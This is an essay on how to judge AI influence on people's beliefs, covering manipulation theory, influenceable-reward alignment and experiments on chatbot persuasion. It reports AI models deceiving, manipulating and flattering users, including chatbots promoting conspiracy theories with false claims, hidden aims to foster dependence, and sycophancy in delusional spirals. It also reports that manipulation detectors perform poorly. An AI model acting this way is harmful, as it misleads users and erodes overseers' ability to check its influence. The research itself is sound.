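A user with only one AI can protect herself by limiting how much its reports can influence her. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α and might otherwise say anything. The user chooses the decision rule that gives her the best expected payoff if a misaligned adviser behaves in the worst possible way.

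They prove that the best rule always amounts to a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside the region as the closest belief inside it, measured by a kind of Bregman distance based on her own payoffs. If she reacted strongly to extreme reports, a misaligned adviser could use them to do great damage. Treating them as moderately strong evidence limits the damage and still lets her learn something from an honest adviser.

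Dworczak and Smolin apply this to a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs further tests. She has evidence from an interview, and an AI has analysed an X-ray. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Before anyone sees the evidence, each source is equally likely to support any probability of illness from 0 to 100%. The table follows from their formula.

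| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value | How she treats a report of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | As 50% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | As 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | As 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | As 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | As 92% |

Suppose the doctor estimates a 30% chance of illness from her own evidence, and the AI reports 97%. If she takes the report at face value, she arrives at 93% and orders the tests. If she thinks the AI is 75% likely to be aligned, she treats the report as 64%, arrives at 43% and doesn't order them. If she thinks it is 90% likely to be aligned, she arrives at 58% and orders them. If missing an illness were worse than ordering a needless test, the trust region would shift upwards, so she would trust high reports more and low reports less.

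With only two possible states, an adviser who is less than 50% likely to be aligned is useless under this rule. With more states, an adviser can be useful at a much lower chance of alignment, in some cases as low as 1 in N for N states. When the user has only two actions and no evidence of her own, she should either trust every report or ignore them all.

Under the trust region rule, the doctor deliberately disagrees with honest advisers. When an aligned AI truthfully reports 97% and she treats it as 64%, the gap is a failure under the agreement criterion, and her belief is less accurate than it could have been. She accepts this because the rule protects her decisions when the AI is misaligned. The rule's main weakness is that she has to know α, and an AI that seldom misleads anyone may look aligned in every case she has checked.

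### Being steered into a good decision

If only the decision matters, a trick that leads someone to choose well seems acceptable. For example, a health assistant's lies about food may get a user to follow the diet he wants to follow. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) objects that persuasion towards good ends can still be manipulative, and that ethical problems remain if the persuasion bypasses a person's reasoning or consent.

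A defender of the criterion can reply that lies rarely affect only one decision. The white lie about a blocked door, for example, could also mislead the rescuer when she later guided survivors out. Withholding facts can also lead to worse decisions. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a result that Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another for every Bayesian, whatever her prior and goals, exactly when the other is a noisier version of it. An AI that blurs or leaves out part of what it knows provides such a version. The omission would therefore never help a rational user who could absorb everything without effort, and for some decisions she would do worse.

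This is a good reply for ideal users, since the AI could tell them the truth, but it is weaker for real ones. The user who chose better from a short summary than from a full manual did so because she made mistakes, and a lie might help such a person too. If the lie affected no later decision, it would satisfy the criterion.

The criterion also takes a person's goals as fixed. Suppose an AI persuades a patient to care less about risk, and she then has an operation she would have refused before. Her decision was bad by her old goals but good by her new ones, and the criterion doesn't determine which goals to use.

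A defender could reply that people also want to make up their own minds, so tricking a user into eating well might leave them worse off overall. But an evaluator would then have to know which kinds of influence let people make up their own minds, and measuring how well their decisions turned out would not show that.

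## The case for judging how the belief was produced

Under the process criterion, an AI may influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, whatever they end up believing. The argument for it starts with cases where bad means produce a good result. Suppose an AI knows that a bridge is unsafe. It dwells on a recent collapse in another city and on how the press treated the engineer responsible, instead of showing this bridge's engineer the test result. She becomes frightened and closes the bridge. Her belief is true, the AI shares it, and she has made the right decision, so the AI passes under the other three criteria. But the AI planted her belief by frightening her. The same fear would have led her to close a sound bridge, and she knows no more about this one than she did before.

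A defender of the correctness criterion can reply that this method would often produce false beliefs if the AI used it for many bridges. So suppose the AI frightens engineers only about bridges that it knows are unsafe. Their beliefs are then accurate every time, so anyone who still objects, as many people would, must be objecting to the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

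Judging the means also has practical advantages. An overseer who can't tell whether a bridge is safe may still notice that the AI withheld a test result or played on someone's fears. On a question with no agreed answer, such as whether to permit assisted dying, the overseer can ask whether the AI changed someone's mind with arguments or with flattery.

The criterion need not be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It seems wrong to condemn him outright, though helping her honestly would have been better. Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it.

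They disagree about why manipulation counts against an action. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to decide. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a manipulated person may still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning for the manipulator's ends, whether or not the victim loses autonomy. He thinks this is true even when the manipulation is meant to benefit the victim, as when a health assistant lies to its user about food. The assistant may have exactly the same goal as the user, but it doesn't leave the user free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

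### Four accounts of manipulation

To apply the process criterion, an evaluator needs to know which means are illegitimate. Threats and lies are fairly easy to recognize. Manipulation is harder, because philosophers agree on many examples of it but not on what the examples have in common.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of their cases is advertising targeted at vulnerable teenagers, who can't easily find out why they saw a particular advertisement. The account also covers framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The main counterexample is nagging. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the aim, but people commonly call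 this manipulative. With AI, the definition may also cover too much, since users can seldom find out why a language model produced one wording rather than another.

Moti Gorin instead defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The frightened engineer is a good example, because the AI chose its story for its effect on her, although the story had no bearing on her bridge. In Gorin's view, a manipulator doesn't have to bypass the victim's reasoning, so even a careful thinker is vulnerable. A job applicant who dresses up for an interview is a difficult case for this definition. A smart outfit is hardly any evidence that the applicant is reliable, and the applicant would have worn it whether reliable or not, but few people would call it manipulation.

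Renzo can avoid this result because he requires the manipulator to intend that the other person respond badly to their reasons. That person may then do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason, as the engineer did. But "reasons" is ambiguous. Suppose a surgeon quotes the survival rate to steer a nervous patient towards an operation that will prolong her life. He is interfering with her response to her reasons if those are her own fears and priorities, but helping her respond to them if they are the medical facts.

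A third account treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when, and only when, it is relevant. A desire should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters most in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Claudia Mills gives a similar account, in which the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

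The best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and then inflames his jealousy. Noggle also describes a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, hoping that her anxiety will make her give in. This is true, so a rule against false statements would not stop him from saying it.

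Emotional blackmail is harder for this account to explain. Suppose a man truthfully tells a friend that he will end their friendship unless she does as he asks. She believes him, and her distress is appropriate. He hasn't tricked her, but he does seem to have manipulated her. In later work, Noggle argues that such pressure makes people act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. That doesn't cover every case, because she may sincerely judge that keeping the friendship is worth doing what he asks.

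The fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug only because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset them. But Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without putting pressure on him, so most defenders claim only that some manipulation works by pressure. Pressure is also not always manipulative. Someone who keeps repeating sound arguments after a friend has asked him to stop is pressing her, but probably not manipulating her.

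Some philosophers combine the accounts, while others, including Shlomo Cohen, think no definition will fit every case. An evaluator can work without a definition by following Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

Most of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends, and it is unclear whether AIs have intentions. The causal-game definition of deception avoids this problem by defining intentions through behaviour. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. By this definition, a system that tested thousands of messages and kept the one that got the most clicks could manipulate people without intending to. This seems the most useful definition for AI systems, because developers often train them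 on people's reactions.

### Faulty by whose standard

The trickery account needs a standard for calling a belief or an emotion faulty. Noggle and Mills use the manipulator's own standard, so he manipulates someone when he tries to give her a belief he considers false or an emotion he considers out of place. Jason Hanna argues that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

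In one version of the bridge example, the tester has crossed wires, and the AI sincerely tells the engineer that a sound bridge is unsafe. Her belief is faulty in fact but not by the AI's standard, and calling this manipulation would be harsh. In another version, the AI thinks the bridge is sound but invents a crack to sell her an inspection. The bridge happens to be unsafe, so her belief is true, but the AI tried to give her a false one. Most people would probably call this manipulation, so the manipulator's standard gives the more natural answer in both versions.

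However, the same standard excuses sincere fanatics. By that standard, someone who believes in a conspiracy and terrifies others about it isn't manipulating them if he thinks their terror is appropriate. The standard could also excuse an AI whose training had led it to believe convenient falsehoods.

The meaning of "faulty" affects how practical the process criterion is. If it means faulty in fact, an evaluator has to know the truth, and not needing to know it was one attraction of judging how the belief was produced. If it means faulty by the AI's standard, she has to find out what the AI believes. She can often recognize hidden influence and pressure without knowing the truth or the AI's beliefs.

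### The prosecutor who hides nothing

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge knows how the prosecutor is steering her and he reports every result truthfully, yet half of the people she convicts are innocent.

| Account | Does he manipulate the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | She knows his aim, his method and its error rate |
| Failure to track reasons | Disputed | She responds correctly to the evidence, but he decided what evidence there would be |
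| Trickery | No | Her 50% belief is the right one given the evidence, and he shares it |
| Pressure | No | He cannot threaten or reward her |

On Gorin's account, the answer depends on which step one examines. An incriminating result makes guilt more likely, so it gives the judge a reason to convict. But the prosecutor chose his investigation by counting convictions and made it only as accurate as he needed to. On Renzo's account, the answer depends on what reasons are. When the judge convicts an innocent person, she responds well to her evidence but badly to the facts.

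The philosopher Daniel Dennett would probably clear the prosecutor of manipulation, since he holds that influence is not manipulative if it involves the person's rationality. *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014) objects that Dennett overlooks the many factors that implicitly influence a rational decision. That objection has limited force here because the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor has arranged.

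Joel Rudinow's example provides a stronger case against him. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated the officer by deceiving him. He seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist too, by arranging her situation so that she had to do what he wanted. The judge is in a similar position. She sees through the prosecutor, but once he has raised the probability of guilt to 50%, her own standard of proof requires her to convict.

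Philosophers disagree about whether arranging someone's situation counts as manipulation. Mills prefers to reserve "manipulation" for influence on a person's psychology. If she is right, Bayesian persuasion in its pure form passes the process criterion, even though 30 innocent people go to prison as a result.

Few users are as well informed as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Someone who asks an AI agent to investigate a supplier rarely knows which files the agent didn't open, or why. The agent's choice of evidence is then hidden influence, even if it reports everything it found. Under the hidden-influence account, steering therefore counts as manipulation at roughly the point where Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption of a known signal fails.

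### Withholding true evidence for a good cause

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a speaker who is trying to lead someone to the truth. Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion, and Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks that he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which requires five conditions:

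1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She considers the claim true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because it might mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The fourth condition excludes a speaker who runs out of time or puts her best arguments first. The fifth excludes politicians and salespeople, whose audiences expect a one-sided case. It also excludes the prosecutor, who has nothing to withhold anyway.

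The photographer who overreacts to forecasts is an example of how rational manipulation conflicts with the other criteria. A weak forecast of rain should lower his estimate of fine weather only from 40% to 35%, and he should still make the trip. If he heard the forecast, he would lower his estimate to 20% and stay home. A friend who wants him to go keeps quiet about it. The photographer makes the better decision, and his estimate of 40% is closer to the correct 35% than 20% would have been. The friend's silence is acceptable under the criteria of correctness and decision quality, but it meets all five of Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation.

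Breakey gives three reasons for thinking this is wrong. First, the photographer has not consented to the method, and it would stop working if the friend explained it to him. Second, the friend treats him as unable to weigh evidence, instead of giving him the forecast and arguing about how much weight it deserves. Third, the decision is the photographer's to make, even if the friend is the better reasoner.

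Withholding the forecast also causes practical problems. The photographer will abandon his belief if he hears the forecast from someone else, and he may then stop trusting his friend. He will also keep overreacting to forecasts. The friend would have done better to tell him that rain was forecast and that the forecaster was barely more reliable than a coin flip.

Breakey allows that rational manipulation may be justified in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes. He also recognizes that expectations are often unclear. For example, a patient may expect her doctor to argue for the best treatment, or to mention everything she would find relevant. The same chatbot may serve as a tutor, an adviser and a shop assistant, so people's expectations of chatbots are probably even less settled, and the fifth condition will be hard to apply.

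### Wrongful persuasion with genuine reasons

Some philosophers argue that a speaker can wrong someone even when she persuades him only by giving him genuine reasons. Suppose she knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants a friend to think it is open. She points out that it is usually open at this hour, that the hours posted in the window include this one, and that none of its customers has mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open. The friend reasons well from what she tells him and makes a wasted trip.

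An evaluator could catch this case by checking the friend's belief, but other cases are harder to catch that way. Suppose a woman has just learned that she is pregnant, and an acquaintance immediately presents excellent arguments for one choice. The woman may end up with true beliefs and a decision that suits her. The objection is that a near-stranger had no standing to press arguments on her before she had thought about the decision herself. An evaluator using only the other three criteria would miss this problem. The same objection may apply to an AI that volunteers advice on private matters.

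Choosing which arguments each audience hears can also be wrong. A politician might talk to one group about jobs and another about gay rights, and avoid mentioning to each group the policies that would lose its votes. Mitchell argues that this selectivity can mislead people even if every argument is rational persuasion. An AI that talks to each user privately can tailor its arguments more precisely than a politician can, and users can't see what it has told others.

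Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, uses the example of someone searching online for a healthier diet. The searcher finds two camps that recommend opposite diets. Both cite real studies, but they rely on different blood markers. The searcher cannot judge which marker matters more, and so may believe whichever camp they find first, even though both give reasons. An evaluator who examined each camp's messages separately would miss the influence of this order.

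### The case for epistemic paternalism

The opposing view, epistemic paternalism, holds that it can be right to control what people learn, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. According to Breakey, who criticizes the view, Alvin Goldman used the term in 1991 for cases where people who control information rely on their own judgment of what will leave an audience better informed. For example, strict rules limit what jurors may hear about a defendant's past misconduct, and schools leave out some true facts that would lead children to false conclusions.

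Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends the view against objections based on autonomy. He argues that autonomy is not at stake when people want accurate beliefs only as a means to something else. Jurors, for example, want them in order to reach the right verdict, and drug researchers want them in order to make safe medicines. Stephen John goes further and argues that scientists should sometimes hide how they work. Many people have an idealized picture of science, so when they learn that climate researchers routinely leave out some data, they begin to doubt true findings.

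Breakey replies that many people also value working things out for themselves. Jurors and drug researchers know about the restrictions and would agree to them, whereas John's scientists would be acting in secret. People who want to correct others' thinking also have biases, and tend to overrate their own rationality.

The paternalists are right that more evidence can make real people's beliefs and decisions worse, as it does for the photographer. But the jury example supports telling the audience what kinds of evidence it will not hear. An AI's developer could similarly announce that the AI leaves out certain kinds of alarming but uninformative evidence, such as single reports of a drug's side effects. Users would then expect the omission and could look for that evidence elsewhere, so leaving it out would not be rational manipulation. This compromise fails only when announcing the omission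 would defeat its purpose, as it would for John's scientists. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the policy works.

### When influence changes the standard of judgment

One way to test whether influence was legitimate is to ask the person who was influenced, but the influence may have changed her answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, a person's cognitive state determines how much she values each thing the AI does, and the AI's actions can change that state.

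In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the AI maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever the interaction lasts at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the total from doing nothing. Bob would object to this before his conversion but approve of it afterward.

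Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgment counts.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in their first views |
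| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
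| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward, since an AI would convert Bob in a single step if only the converted Bob's opinion counted. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after it has already affected them. Training may therefore reward flattery, false authority and hiding information.

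Judging by the person's initial views also has problems, though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the AI will keep him that way and convert him again if he recovers. Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their starting point. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though his satisfaction would be −10 at every step.

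Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, in which "UD" means unambiguous desirability. A way of behaving, π, is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total value as someone in state θ would judge it. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI must choose one that no other beats in the eyes of some version of the person without being worse in the eyes of another. This permits teaching or therapy that every version would welcome. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because each version of him objects to what the other wants.

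They also find that the same ratings can result from good influence as well as bad. Suppose an AI plays someone difficult music that he hates at first and later loves. His ratings could match Bob's, but many people would approve of the AI's influence. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from the before and after judgments alone, and needs other information, such as how the AI brought about the change. This is a good argument for the process criterion, though it doesn't settle which means are legitimate.

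The paper is mainly about changing preferences. Beliefs differ from preferences because, when a question has a true answer, an evaluator has a reason to favor one standard over the others. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI could judge outcomes as a person would if her beliefs were correct, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving her.

The problem returns when an AI changes how someone judges evidence. If it persuades her to distrust doctors and trust an online healer, she will later look at the same facts and approve of having been persuaded. Breakey's test is whether the method would survive being explained to the person, and here the result depends on whether she hears the explanation before or after she is persuaded. Requiring approval from both her earlier and her later self would rule out this kind of persuasion, but also some honest arguments. A committed opponent of assisted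 dying might not want anyone to talk him out of his view, however good their reasons.

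## What experiments and records of use show

Formal models show that an AI could win people's agreement without informing them, but finding out how well this works requires evidence from real users. Since late 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of people talk with chatbots instructed to change their minds. Nearly all of these experiments measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's position. Some also checked whether the position, or the argument for it, was true.

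### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

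Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than models using storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy in the study. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed around 40% of the original effect.

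The researchers also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
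|---|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending whichever candidate reply a second model predicted would persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | No significant effect | +4.9 |
| An instruction to use made-up information | No significant effect | −2.5 |

The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but false claims added nothing once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Instructing the AI to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims only slightly. With the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would persuade best, the AI made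 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

Participants in these experiments gave opinions on policy questions, which have no agreed correct answers. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of what the AI said, not of what people believed afterwards. Someone could hear several false claims and still end up with the opinion they would have held if fully informed. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

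### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories are false, so they allow a more direct test of whether persuasion brings people closer to the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

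| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change in belief when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Each version of GPT-4o in the first two rows moved people about equally far towards its side, whether it argued for or against a theory. An evaluator who measured only agreement would score the two sides alike, although they had opposite effects on accuracy. If we read the 0–100 rating as a probability, someone who started at the average of 55% had a squared error of 0.30 on a false theory. An average conversation with the GPT-4o without safeguards would raise that error to 0.47 if the chatbot argued for the theory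 and lower it to 0.18 if it argued against.

In the first experiment, participants favoured the less truthful side. They rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and they found the chatbot more collaborative when it argued for the theories. Their trust in AI also rose more after those conversations. Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for misleading people.

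Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of its claims that were clearly false when it argued for a theory from 23% to 6%, and reduced its effect on belief by almost two-thirds. Its effect when arguing against theories barely changed. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. But even when it argued for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. The remaining 4.6-point rise in belief shows that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements, as the truthful flatterer did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

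GPT-5.2 resisted without any such instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and participants' belief fell by an average of 14 points. The three other models in that experiment usually complied, and the share of their claims that were false ranged from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Correcting the falsehoods also worked. After the chatbot without safeguards promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it started. In the final experiment, participants who had heard arguments against a theory also received a correction, and they kept their new doubts. This is close to Breakey's test of whether influence would survive an explanation of the method,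 and only the influence against conspiracy theories did. However, these corrections came immediately and from the people running the experiment, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one.

Some evidence suggests that arguments for the truth are more likely to change people's minds by a large amount than arguments against it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. The later experiments showed the same pattern. This evidence is encouraging but modest, partly because a person who starts at 55 has more room to move down than up.

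The advantage was clearer when participants wrote mock social media posts. After hearing arguments against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments in favour raised the share who would post in support by at most 9 points, even with models that had substantially changed private beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. But the posts were never published, and all the participants started out unsure, so committed believers and sceptics might react differently.

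### Questions with known answers

The newest experiments use questions with a definite right answer. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered the questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's original answer, which was right about half the time.

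Students switched to the model's answer in 79% of these final conversations. It persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% means a pure guess.

That combination is bad for accuracy. The expected Brier score of a student with average confidence would have worsened from about 0.26 before the conversation to 0.42 afterwards. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Agreeing with the model could not have helped on average, because the experiment was designed so that the model was right only about half the time. Students could have improved by telling the model's good arguments from its bad ones, but they showed no sign of being able to.

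In the paper's later experiments, true claims did have an advantage, but only when participants were already very confident in their original answer. They had no such advantage when the AI gave static hints, which were answers without arguments.

Telling participants the right answers did help. Across the four experiments, participants who received this feedback trusted a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they were persuaded by the consistently wrong model 48% of the time and by the consistently right one only 38%. The argument that users can learn an AI's habits from its record therefore holds only if they soon find out when it was wrong, and people often ask an AI about things they cannot check.

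### Recognizing manipulation in a conversation

An evaluator might be able to tell from the transcript when an AI is misleading users, even if the users can't. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. For example, a participant might say they felt lonely, while the model had instructions to make them dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, the participant rated a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support.

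The researchers then had GPT-4o score every transcript using methods that other teams had built to detect manipulation, deception or persuasion. They compared the scores with how far each participant's belief had moved in either direction.

| What the method scores | Correlation with the size of the change in belief |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.14 |
| Use of any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.02 |
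| Truthfulness | 0.00 |
| Deception | 0.01 |
| Manipulation, with a method built for courtroom dialogue | 0.04 |
| Manipulation, with a method built for film dialogue | −0.02 |

Only the correlation for overall persuasiveness was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model was still off by an average of 14 points, which is only slightly better than always predicting no change, since beliefs moved by about 16 points on average.

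These results show that an evaluator cannot count suspicious tactics to estimate how much people's beliefs have changed. The tactics may have had little effect, or the methods may have detected them badly, since several of the methods were built for very different kinds of dialogue. The results do not refute the process criterion, under which an AI that tries to frighten an engineer into closing a bridge has done something wrong even if she ignores it.

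Differences between people may be another reason why transcripts predict so little. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants what they believed after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs. The rest shifted sharply early on, then partly shifted back, and ended an average of 44 points closer to the model's position. A developer who looked only at the average across all participants would miss this division. However, knowing more about each person may not be enough to predict whose beliefs will change, because Shen and colleagues' models did not consistently make better predictions when given participants' demographic details and personality scores.

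Google DeepMind measured tactics and effects separately in one evaluation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By this definition, manipulation always harms a person's decision-making process, whether or not it also leads to a harmful outcome. The researchers measured harm to the process by how often the AI used eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. As a stand-in for harmful outcomes, they measured changes in what people believed and did.

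The evaluation involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Both versions changed people's policy views more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other. In the other areas, instructions to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening existing beliefs about investments and at reversing preferences between supplements. In most comparisons, the effects on participants in India differed from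 those on participants in the UK and US.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting.

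Akbulut and colleagues also point out that their measure of effects includes ordinary persuasion, so someone who changed their mind because of a sound argument counts the same as someone the model frightened. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the accuracy of their automated judge, so the evaluation cannot link tactics to effects in finance or health.

Users may notice errors without recognizing their cause. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who saw the right answers could tell roughly how often the model had been wrong. But those who used the consistently wrong model, which had been instructed to mislead them, thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as such instructions. An evaluator who applied the process criterion by asking users would have trouble distinguishing honest mistakes from instructed deception.

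### Mutual validation in real conversations

In most of these experiments, the AI tried to move people towards a position that someone else had chosen. A sycophantic chatbot, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model, instead reinforces whatever its users already suspect. Evidence that this happens in real use comes mainly from people who believe a chatbot harmed them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 such people, many of whom belonged to a support group. A language model marked over 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, often about new scientific theories or the chatbot's supposed consciousness.

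The sycophancy figure is an imperfect measure because it includes messages that summarize what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. The automated labels also matched the majority view of human raters only 78% of the time in a test sample.

Frequent flattery does not establish that the flattery changed anyone's beliefs, because the users might have become just as deluded with a less agreeable chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using a similar set of donated logs, also from 19 people. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. A version in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user.

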